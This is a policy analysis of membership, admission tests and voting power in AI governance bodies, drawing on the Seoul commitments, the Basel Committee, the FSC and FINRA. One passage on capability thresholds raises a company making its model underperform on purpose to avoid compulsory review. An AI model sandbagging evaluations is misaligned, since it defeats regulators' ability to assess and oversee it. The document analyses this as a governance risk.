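| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

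Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Irregular examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in a test of finding software flaws and found that the model had used memorised code in about 80% of them. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

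Anyone can download the largest models, but few have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An attacker could rent that equipment or use a smaller model. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

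A body that sets a single waiting period for all dangerous capabilities will therefore wait too long for some and not long enough for others. It would do better to estimate the lag for each danger separately. These cyber estimates, for example, are of little use for predicting the lag in biology.

### Whether exclusion explains open-weight releases

Companies publish model weights for reasons that have little to do with membership in governance bodies. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang has said that the most advanced capabilities should be open to as many people as possible. There is no public sign that Z.ai wanted to join the Frontier Model Forum, so it looks more like a company that chose not to join than one that was excluded. Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, which shows that a company can exercise some restraint without being a member.

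Forum members also publish model weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two months after joining the Forum, and Amazon, another member, made Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index. Admitting Z.ai would not by itself have stopped it from publishing GLM-5.3's weights. The Forum would also have needed a rule against publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, and Z.ai would have had to accept it.

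### Losing access to models

A government can lack a vote on the rules for AI, or it can lose access to a model its hospitals and companies rely on. The second problem became more prominent in 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, because their developers decided which security researchers and organisations could use them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, objects less to such restrictions than to the lack of published criteria and of any appeal for those left out.

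In June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as Mythos, the US government issued an order barring foreign access to the company's best models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom have seats in the G7, but their citizens lost access along with everyone else. RUSI notes that G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies soon afterwards, at their summit in Evian, and did not discuss the order. A seat on a governance body does not guarantee access to models when another government controls the developer. Customers also don't normally need their country to have a seat, since those in most countries use American models without any say in the rules.

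For many governments, access to AI is a more urgent concern than regulation. Chatham House finds that developing countries often prioritize computing power, data and infrastructure over writing their own regulations, and that worry about access has made middle powers less keen on strict rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization appeals to this concern by promising to match countries with suppliers.

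RUSI expects restrictions to push countries towards national or open-weight models. The European Commission has proposed measures to expand European AI tools and computing capacity, and a British group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI also cites Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Middle East. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

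This movement predates the 2026 restrictions. Falcon dates from 2023, and Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. Governments also want models that work well in local languages and support domestic industry. The order to Anthropic probably strengthened their case for funding plans they already had.

Data on developers' choices support the same conclusion but have other explanations. In May, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used models from the leading American and Chinese laboratories about equally. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese models tripled, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The Chinese share of the combined total therefore rose from about 50% to 64%. Mint attributes the shift partly to unpredictable access to American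 models. But GLM-5.2 also came out in June, and Chinese models are much cheaper, so some customers would have switched anyway.

National models have so far posed little danger of their own at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied economies without a frontier developer and found that even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had trained models with less computing power than the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's frontier AI law. A national developer would also give its government a company it could regulate directly. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A country that adapts Alibaba's Qwen instead of developing its own model gains more control over how it uses Qwen, but no say in how Alibaba trains the next version.

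### The Seoul safety commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments offer some evidence on whether including outsiders changes their behavior. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish, by the Paris summit of February 2025, a safety framework explaining how they would do this.

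AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists 16 original signatories, including all six current Forum members. The other ten were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (which makes Falcon), xAI and Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025.

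*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. It scored each one against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table separates the Forum's members from the other signatories.

| Signatories | Number | Published a framework | Average score of published frameworks |
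|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 6 | 6 | 24% |
| Others | 14 | 6 | 14% |

The outsiders that published frameworks were Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They put IBM and Samsung in neither group, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that had failed to publish, which implies that these two are the others. If a missing framework counts as zero, the outsiders' average falls to 6%.

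Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) account for much of the members' lead. The other four members average 19%, and G42, an outsider from Abu Dhabi, scored higher than each of them with 24%. However, SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the scores, had helped G42 write its framework. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model report that its framework had led people to expect.

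Signing had no visible effect on the Chinese companies. By November 2025, none of the three that signed had published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. Signing may have had more effect elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the known frameworks in 2025, around or after the deadline. Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it, since by November 2025 it had also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators one.

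The Forum's influence explains at most part of the difference between the two groups. The Forum requires applicants to publish safety guidelines, so it selects companies already willing to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Large companies can also more easily pay for the staff and tests that a good framework requires. Comparing Amazon and Meta before and after they joined doesn't help much to isolate the Forum's effect, because they became members only one day before the Seoul announcement.

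Companies' records on their earlier promises to the White House leave the same uncertainty about whether membership helps. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies, and the six Forum members scored highest, each with at least 66%. But the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September, and six of those seven are now in the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored below all the members. This might suggest that membership helps, but Inflection's score could also reflect the loss of most of its staff, whom Microsoft hired in 2024.

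Signing the Seoul commitments was a weak form of inclusion. Signatories got no vote on later rules and faced no penalty for missing the publication deadline, so Zhipu's and Mistral's failure to publish does not show how they would behave as full members of a governance body.

Outsiders' conduct can also affect how members behave. Several of the 12 frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer, so a company using one could decide that releasing a dangerous capability adds little risk once an open-weight model has it. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

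## Rules for admitting members

When a developer outside a governance body can undo the body's restrictions by publishing a similar model, the members have a practical reason to want that developer to join. Whether it can join depends on the body's admission test, which is the condition for becoming a member. Six kinds of test are common, and many bodies combine two or more.

### Six admission tests

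| Test | Whom it tends to leave out | Who decides | How people can abuse it | Appeal against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Rivals, critics and anyone the founders overlook | The founders or the host | Rewarding friends | None, since nobody applies |
| Capability threshold | Small developers, states without an AI industry | Whoever runs the tests | Moving the threshold or picking convenient tests | Feasible, because someone else can repeat the tests |
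| Safety record | Careless developers, and new ones with no record | Usually the members | Reading vague criteria strictly for a competitor | Feasible if the criteria are specific |
| Shared values | States with different political systems | The members | Counting allies as like-minded whatever they do | Rare |
| Region | Everyone elsewhere | The members | Redrawing the region to suit them | Rare |
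| Openness to all | Formally nobody, in practice those without staff to send | An administrator, or a vote of members | Joining in large numbers to swing a vote | Seldom needed |

Invitation is the quickest method. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British government invited 28 participants to the ministers' day of the Bletchley summit, and that the same group attended the Seoul summit in 2024. But invited members depend on the other members' goodwill. Russia belonged to the G8 until 2014, when the other seven suspended it over its annexation of Crimea.

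A capability threshold gives companies opposite incentives depending on whether the body is voluntary or compulsory. A company hoping to join a voluntary club such as the Frontier Model Forum would want to score above the threshold, and might train its model on public test questions to do so. A company facing compulsory review, as under Demis Hassabis's plan, would rather score just below it. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but doesn't stop a company from making its model underperform on purpose.

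Even a careful new company will find it difficult to show a safety record. A body could give such a company a provisional seat and set a deadline for it to publish a safety framework and pass an outside review. The members could remove a company that missed the deadline, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

Tests of shared values can be strict or very loose. Stix observes that the EU limits its choice of partners by seeking "like-minded" countries with a similar commitment to fundamental rights. Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, has been less selective. The Daily Jagran's *India Joins US-Led Global Push To Protect AI Supply Chains* reports that the group had 24 signatories less than a year after its launch, including Kazakhstan, which also signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

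A regional body can open a particular treaty to outsiders. Of the 13 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention by February 2025, four were from outside Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States), according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All four had helped draft the convention. Once it is in force, non-European states that did not help draft it can join only by invitation, which any existing party can block.

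Bodies that present themselves as open to all may still screen applicants. The World AI Cooperation Organization sets no conditions for membership, but its Council votes on each application, and the Linux Foundation vets companies that want to join Nvidia's security alliance.

A refused applicant rarely has anywhere to appeal, and the early history of the United Nations suggests that an appeal achieves little if members keep a veto. The UN Charter opens membership to "peace-loving" states that accept its obligations and can carry them out. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that members could not add their own conditions, such as the Soviet Union's demand that other states be admitted at the same time as Italy. The Soviet Union continued to block Italy until 1955, when 16 states entered together in a package deal.

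### Admission in stages

Founders who fear that newcomers will weaken the rules can admit them gradually. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this can produce deeper cooperation than founding a large body all at once. In outline, it works like this:

1. The states that want the strictest rules found the body and write the rules among themselves.
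2. They admit the state whose preferences are closest to theirs, provided that it accepts the existing rules.
3. They wait for other states' preferences to move closer to their own, and admit each one when it is near enough.

The rules last because too few newcomers join at a time to change them. Downs and colleagues call this a structure-induced equilibrium, in which the decision procedure keeps an outcome in place even if many members would prefer another.

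The example of eleven states sharing a body of water, from the earlier discussion of treaty size, illustrates this. Suppose each state prefers a pollution limit equal to its number. States 1 to 5 are the founding members and choose a limit of 3, the median of their preferences. Assume that any later change needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, a rule invented for this example.

| Newest member | Total members | Votes needed to change the limit | Members who want a looser limit |
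|---|---|---|---|
| State 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| State 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| State 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| State 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The limit of 3 survives until state 9 joins and gives the states that want a looser limit enough votes to change it. If the first eight states had founded the body together and voted by simple majority, they would have chosen a limit between 4 and 5. The members could have kept the limit of 3 by making state 9 wait until it too preferred that limit. Only five of the nine states would then have wanted a looser limit, one fewer than needed to change it.

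Downs and colleagues compared their argument about admitting members gradually with the history of the European Union and with twenty environmental agreements. Gilligan explains the European case by arguing that countries less keen on integration would never have accepted a treaty as ambitious as the one six states signed in Rome in 1957. But the GATT also admitted most of its members gradually, and Bearce and colleagues found that its effect on trade shrank as its membership grew. A decision rule that stops newcomers from loosening existing rules can also let them block new ones. This is a serious drawback in AI, where a body may need to tighten its rules several times a year.

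Admitting members in stages also works only if the founders want strict rules, because it protects lax rules just as well. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum were leading developers, which does not mean they wanted strict rules.

Outsiders must also want to join. Countries accepted European rules partly to gain access to a large common market. An AI body would have to offer a careless developer something that outsiders cannot get, such as early warnings about attacks.

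The main objection to staging is that latecomers inherit rules they did not write, and founders can exploit this. In 1970, as Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway began talks to join the European Community, its six members agreed to give their fishing boats equal access to one another's waters. The applicants had much richer fishing grounds than the six, but obtained only temporary exceptions. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972, partly because of fishing, and fishing rights were still a grievance in Britain when it voted to leave in 2016.

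### The Basel Committee's enlargement

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, grew from 13 members to 27 in 2009. The 13 were the United States, Canada, Japan and ten European countries. In March the committee invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia and South Korea to join. In June it invited Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey.

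The financial crisis prompted the change. It had begun in countries that wrote the standards, which made their monopoly hard to defend, and in November 2008 G20 leaders told financial standard-setters to review their membership. Around 100 countries had adopted or planned to adopt the Committee's previous standard, Basel II, although most of them had no seat. The excluded countries had not gained seats by founding a rival committee or rejecting the Committee's work.

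Doubling the membership did not slow the Committee down. The original members took five years to turn their first proposal for Basel II, made in 1999, into a final text. The enlarged Committee proposed Basel III in December 2009 and published it a year later. The new standard was also stricter. It raised the minimum for banks' most reliable form of capital from 2% to 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. The crisis had created unusual pressure for quick and strict rules, so this case does not show that enlargement is always harmless.

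The new members seem to have had little influence on the result. *Emerging Countries and Basel III* (Andrew Walter, 2016) found that they remained little engaged in the Committee's work. *Global Financial Regulation* (Emily Jones and Peter Knaack, 2019) argues that regulators from the established members continued to dominate, helped by greater expertise and long-standing contacts. Many banks in emerging economies already held more capital than Basel III required, so their governments had less to argue about. Some newcomers did get provisions they needed. Australia, for example, had too few government bonds for its banks to meet a new rule on liquid assets, and the standard allowed banks in such countries to use a credit line from the central bank instead.

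At least on paper, the newcomers complied better than many of the founders. The Committee's reviewers examined each jurisdiction's capital rules between 2012 and 2016. They rated 12 of the 14 new members compliant and the other two, Indonesia and South Korea, largely compliant. They rated the United States largely compliant and the European Union, whose rules covered nine of the original members, materially non-compliant.

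Several governments amended their rules during the reviews, so membership probably improved compliance by exposing governments to scrutiny. But the reviews compared written rules with Basel III and did not measure how strictly supervisors enforced them. Some non-member countries also adopted parts of Basel III.

The founders therefore lost very little by admitting new members. An AI body might find this harder to repeat, because banks want foreign regulators to trust their home country's rules, whereas a company that publishes model weights can find users abroad without anyone's approval.

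### The Paris Call

The Basel Committee chose its new members. President Emmanuel Macron of France used a more open method for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed on 9 November 2026. Any government or company can still endorse it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these first signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
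- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out Sakana AI. The three governments may have signed late, or one of the lists may be wrong.

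The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have a way to shut down models they control. The text does not give anyone a seat, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* points out that it is not binding.

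Cohere's decision to sign the Call fits its chief executive's position in September, when he objected to who was writing the rules, not to guardrails themselves. But the Call requires so little of Cohere that a company that disliked rules could also have signed it.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although it had no admission test. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. All four therefore seem to have chosen not to join. Open membership means that powerful actors cannot complain of being excluded, but it does not give them a reason to join.

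The absentees do sign some declarations. A week later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, which commits them to protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* lists Japan and the United Kingdom among the partners. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord in September, while Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. Companies and governments evidently decide which declarations to sign based on their content and backers.

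An earlier Paris declaration, whose admission rule was as open as that of the 2026 Call, gives the same impression. At the AI summit in February 2025, 58 countries signed a text on open and inclusive AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. According to the Dutch list, the United Kingdom later signed the 2026 Call, which concentrates on security, but China did not.

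Macron apparently hopes that others will follow. Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children* quotes him as planning to advance European regulation and then push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. This resembles admission in stages. EU law gives him some leverage because foreign companies must obey it to sell in Europe, but the Call gives him almost none. Its signatories promise to publish test results in a public repository, so Google can read them without signing.

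The Montreal Protocol gave outsiders reasons to join. Its members agreed not to trade the restricted chemicals with non-members, and later set up a fund to help poorer members comply. Every UN member state eventually joined. An AI body could similarly reserve confidential warnings or mutual recognition of test results for members, but it would lose some of the safety benefit of sharing them widely.

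### Who should attend the AI summits

The summit series has no permanent membership rule, so each host has decided whom to invite. Velasco and colleagues compare four options:

- **The host decides.** This is quick and lets the host adapt the list to its agenda, but attendance may change from year to year and look like favouritism.
- **A fixed group meets published criteria.** Members can follow issues from one summit to the next and newcomers know what to aim for, but a few powerful countries may dominate.
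- **A core group is joined by guests.** The host can bring in new views without losing continuity, though guests may resent the core.
- **Every country may attend.** This gives the summit the most legitimacy and makes ambitious agreements hardest.

The 2025 Paris summit, where more than 90 countries were expected, offers some evidence about the last option. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticises the near disappearance of risk from the programme, with companies' safety frameworks presented in hotels around the city instead. The French hosts had also chosen a broader agenda and wanted to promote investment, so the long guest list was probably not the main cause.

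Velasco and colleagues recommend two tracks. A core group would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, with leading laboratories taking part in some form, and a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Countries could qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent or regulation. On this basis, the memo lists 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

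Unlike the G7, this core would include China. But it would be much smaller than the group at Bletchley, which had 29 participants, including the British hosts. It would leave out thirteen of them, including all three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and both Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile). Kenya would be left out even though it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which had only ten members when the memo appeared.

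The criteria also need more precision. The memo joins them with "and/or" and sets no minimum for any of them, so Kenya could not tell what it would have to do to qualify. Core members would control both tracks, because they would choose the hosts and set the main agenda, and their committee could propose countries for the wider group.

A second track for non-members can also become permanent. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a Friends Group, which has about 50 countries according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), but joining it does not lead to membership of the G7.

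### A credible way in

An outsider will apply only if it has a reasonable chance and the seat is worth the trouble. Let *V* be the value of a seat, *k* the cost of applying and *q* the chance of admission. Let *O* be its outside option, the best result it can get without the body, for example by joining a rival. If a refused applicant can still fall back on its outside option, applying is worthwhile when

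qV + (1 − q)O − k > O, which simplifies to **q > k/(V − O)**.

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider values a seat at 10 and its outside option at 4, and that the effort of applying subtracts 2. Applying is then worthwhile only if the chance of admission is at least one in three. If a slow decision reduces the value of the seat to 7, the chance must be at least two in three. An abstainer that values its outside option more than the seat will not apply, however fair the procedure is.

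Published criteria make applying easier and let a company judge its chances. They should be specific enough to settle most cases, for example by naming a set of tests, a minimum score and the documents a company must publish. Stix recommends settling membership procedures while setting up an institution. This is sensible because founders will find it harder to be impartial once a competitor has applied. However, applicants may do only what the criteria measure, so the body also needs some power to reject a company that meets them on paper but ignores them in practice.

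A deadline of perhaps 90 days for deciding on applications would stop members from keeping a competitor out by never answering. The body should give written reasons for a refusal and say when the applicant may try again. Complicated cases might need an extension, but giving the applicant a provisional seat would be better than making it wait another year.

Independent reviewers are especially important when members compete with the applicant. The reviewers could examine confidential evidence without showing it to rivals, and a separate panel could hear appeals. Members would lose some control over whom they share secrets with, but they could keep the right to temporarily withhold the most sensitive information from a newcomer, provided they let the newcomer help write the rules.

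The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, combines published criteria with a formal evaluation. A candidate country first attends as an observer, then undergoes a review of its laws and how well they work, and becomes a member if the results are good enough. The existing members still make the final decision. Indonesia became an observer in 2018 and a member in 2023, and five years would be far too long for an AI company.

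Criteria for AI also need regular revision, probably at least once a year, because a capability threshold that identifies the leaders today may admit almost everyone a year later. Under its charter, the Basel Committee is to review its membership periodically and consider how important a country's banks are to international stability. Founders could misuse a review to tighten the criteria just as a rival meets them. To prevent this, a body could announce changes in advance, judge pending applications by the old criteria and, in light of the fishing dispute, let applicants comment on any rule it adopts while they wait.

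## Votes, reserved seats and independent directors

An admitted company may still never change a decision with its vote. Its influence depends on both how many votes it holds and how many a decision requires.

### Measuring the power of a vote

Suppose a standards body has three large developers with 3 votes each and two small ones with 1 vote each, and a decision needs 6 of the 11 votes. The small developers hold 18% of the votes but can never change the result. Any two large developers can pass a proposal by themselves, while one large developer and both small ones together have only 5 votes.

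The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members whose yes votes would pass a proposal, then counts the members in each combination who could defeat the proposal by switching to no. Each such case is a swing, and a member's index is its share of all the swings. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used the method in 1965 to criticise a county board in New York. By his account of its rules, three of the six supervisors had votes but no swings.

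If the standards body requires 7 votes, two large developers need the support of either the third or one of the small ones. Each large developer then has 7 of the 27 swings (cases where its vote is decisive) and each small one has 3. The small developers together hold 22% of the voting power, slightly more than their share of the votes. The last column of the table shows how many of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

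| Votes needed | Swings, each large developer | Swings, each small developer | Power of both small developers | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 16 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 22% | 13 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 29% | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 18% | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 1 |

Raising the number of votes required does not steadily help the small members. At 9 votes, all three large developers have to agree, but they need nobody else's support. At 11, every member has a veto, and the body would hardly ever decide anything.

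The index assumes that all combinations of votes are equally likely, but real members have interests in common. If the three large developers always vote together, their 9 votes meet any requirement up to 9, and the small developers have no influence despite their 22%. If the large developers usually split two to one, the small ones have more influence than the index indicates. An index of zero is more reliable, because a member with that score cannot be decisive however the others vote.

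A small developer with an index of zero has a token seat, though it may still learn things in meetings and persuade people.

### Equal chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

A voting chamber is a class of members that holds a fixed share of the votes however many members it has. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the forest-labelling body, has an economic, a social and an environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the North (broadly, richer countries) and the South (broadly, poorer countries). Within each half, organisations share 90% of the votes and individuals share 10%, according to FSC's US office. The founders gave economic interests a quarter of the votes, and members raised this to a third in 1996.

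Chambers prevent a group from gaining voting power by recruiting more members. Suppose 100 companies belong to the northern half of the economic chamber and 10 organisations belong to the southern half of the social chamber. Each half has a sixth of all votes, and organisations hold nine-tenths of that sixth, or 15% of the total. Each company therefore has 0.15% of the votes and each southern social organisation has 1.5%. If another 100 companies join the northern half of the economic chamber, each company's share there halves and all other members' shares stay the same.

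In the *Allied Tube* case, by contrast, steel companies and their allies won by packing a meeting with recruits, where all votes counted equally. Chambers would have limited their gain unless the recruits had enrolled in one meant for other interests. A chamber system therefore needs rules for assigning members to chambers, and in 2025 FSC members passed a motion on criteria for assigning newcomers.

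FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* sets three conditions for passing a motion:

- Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power take part.
- A majority in each chamber votes in favour, leaving out abstentions.
- Two-thirds of all votes are in favour, again leaving out abstentions.

Requiring a majority in each chamber protects a chamber from being outvoted by the other two, which together have exactly the two-thirds of total votes needed to pass a motion. But it also makes motions easy to block. If everyone votes, the northern half of the economic chamber, with a sixth of the total votes, can defeat a motion that every other member supports.

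The FSC has nevertheless kept making decisions for three decades, and its members voted on 36 motions at the 2025 assembly. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, from the campaign group Earthsight, accuses the wood industry of organising to veto the most important reforms. But one of its main examples is a 2022 decision to relax a rule against certifying companies that had turned natural forest into plantations. That change needed majorities among environmental and social members too, so it is better evidence that companies can win over the other chambers than that they obstruct them.

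Equal votes also do not satisfy people who feel that their chamber does not speak for them. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* records one motion before the 2025 assembly to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and another to change the split between individuals and organisations. Conflict can also continue outside the assembly. *The Role of Multistakeholder Initiatives in the Radicalization of Resistance* (Maher, Pedemonte-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) examines the FSC's part in the conflict between the Mapuche, an Indigenous people in Chile, and the forestry industry.

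An AI body could divide its members into chambers as the FSC does, but it would need to meet more often than the FSC's assembly, which meets every three years, because an AI safety test may be obsolete within months.

### FINRA's reserved seats

FINRA, the American brokers' regulator on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal, reserves board seats by company size and adds governors from outside the industry. Its board has 22 seats, according to FINRA:

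| Governors | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) | 3 | Small firms |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms |
| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms |
| Other parts of the industry | 3 | The board |
| Public | 11 | The board |
| Chief executive | 1 | Holds the seat by virtue of the job |

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counted 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones in April. Since each group elects three governors, a large firm's vote has about 18 times the weight of a small firm's. Separate elections protect both groups, because small firms could win every elected seat if all firms voted together, and large firms could do so if votes were allocated by revenue.

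A committee of the board nominates candidates for the elected seats, but firms can also nominate someone by petition. A petition needs signatures from 3% of the firms in the same size class, which in 2026 meant 5 large firms or 86 small ones. A similar right would be useful to a small AI company that distrusted the board's choices.

Under FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, public governors must outnumber industry governors, and they currently do so by 11 to 10. The chief executive holds the remaining seat on the 22-member board. When the full board votes, the public governors need at least one other vote to win, and the chief executive can produce a tie by siding with the industry governors. The chair is an industry governor but has little power beyond presiding over meetings.

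### Why brokers cannot walk out

Brokers accept this arrangement largely because federal law gives them no choice. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to form associations that regulate their own members, supervised by the federal securities regulator, the SEC. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to one. The law also requires an association to give its members fair representation in choosing directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities.

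Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's rules bind its members with the force of law. The SEC approves the rules and can add to them or delete them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has created bodies with similar powers for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

FINRA can end a broker's business by expelling it, but a developer expelled from a voluntary, private AI body could keep selling its models. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) makes this objection to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which has no government regulator backing it as the SEC backs FINRA.

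Thomas concludes that a full version for AI needs a statute to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. The statute would also have to give a government agency the final say, because courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government approval. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards.

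A body can also give outsiders far more voting power if membership is compulsory. Brokers, for example, cannot leave if the public governors outvote them. Members of a voluntary body can leave, and many forestry companies backed other labels when the FSC's voting system left them in a minority. A voluntary AI body that gave outsiders a majority might likewise lose the developers whose models it most needed to test.

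### Who appoints and pays independent directors

Most proposals for an American AI regulator include independent directors, but they differ over how many. Axios reported that Hassabis wanted them to hold a majority and had in mind winners of the Turing Award in computing. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a mix of independent directors and industry representatives but gives no numbers. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that a mix is not enough and calls for a public-interest majority.

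An independent director does not necessarily represent the public. FINRA's definition of independence excludes only people with a "material business relationship" with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation, so a retired banker with no remaining ties to brokers may qualify but might not take the side of small investors.

Critics have long made this complaint about FINRA. In *FINRA Governance Review* (2017), Stoltmann and Edwards found that many public governors had arrived after long careers on Wall Street. The chairman at the time had first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor and was later reclassified as a public one, although he still worked for the same insurance company. The report comes from an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so its choice of examples is hardly neutral, but anyone could check the careers it describes.

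FINRA's current public governors include former executives of Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Piper Sandler, two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading, and the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund. People with this experience can tell when the industry is exaggerating the cost of a rule, but FINRA's list includes nobody from a group that campaigns for investors.

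*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) mentions a related worry called "composition drift", in which the people in the public seats acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities, even though the number of public seats stays the same.

FINRA's board chooses its own public governors from its nominating committee's list, so existing members can keep picking people like themselves. When FINRA was being set up in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator proposed that investor groups choose the public governors instead. An equivalent for AI would let consumer, labour and civil liberties groups fill some seats without the companies' approval.

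Thomas prefers directors whom both sides accept. A committee with an independent majority would nominate each candidate, who would then need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the winner. Terms would last more than four years, and only the board could remove a director. He considers this protection very important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

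Double approval gives the industry a veto over the people who oversee it. On a board with seven industry governors and nine independent ones, four industry governors can reject every candidate they find too strict, and the independent majority disappears if two independent seats fall vacant. The rules could prevent this by keeping departing governors in office until their successors arrive, or by letting the supervisor fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days.

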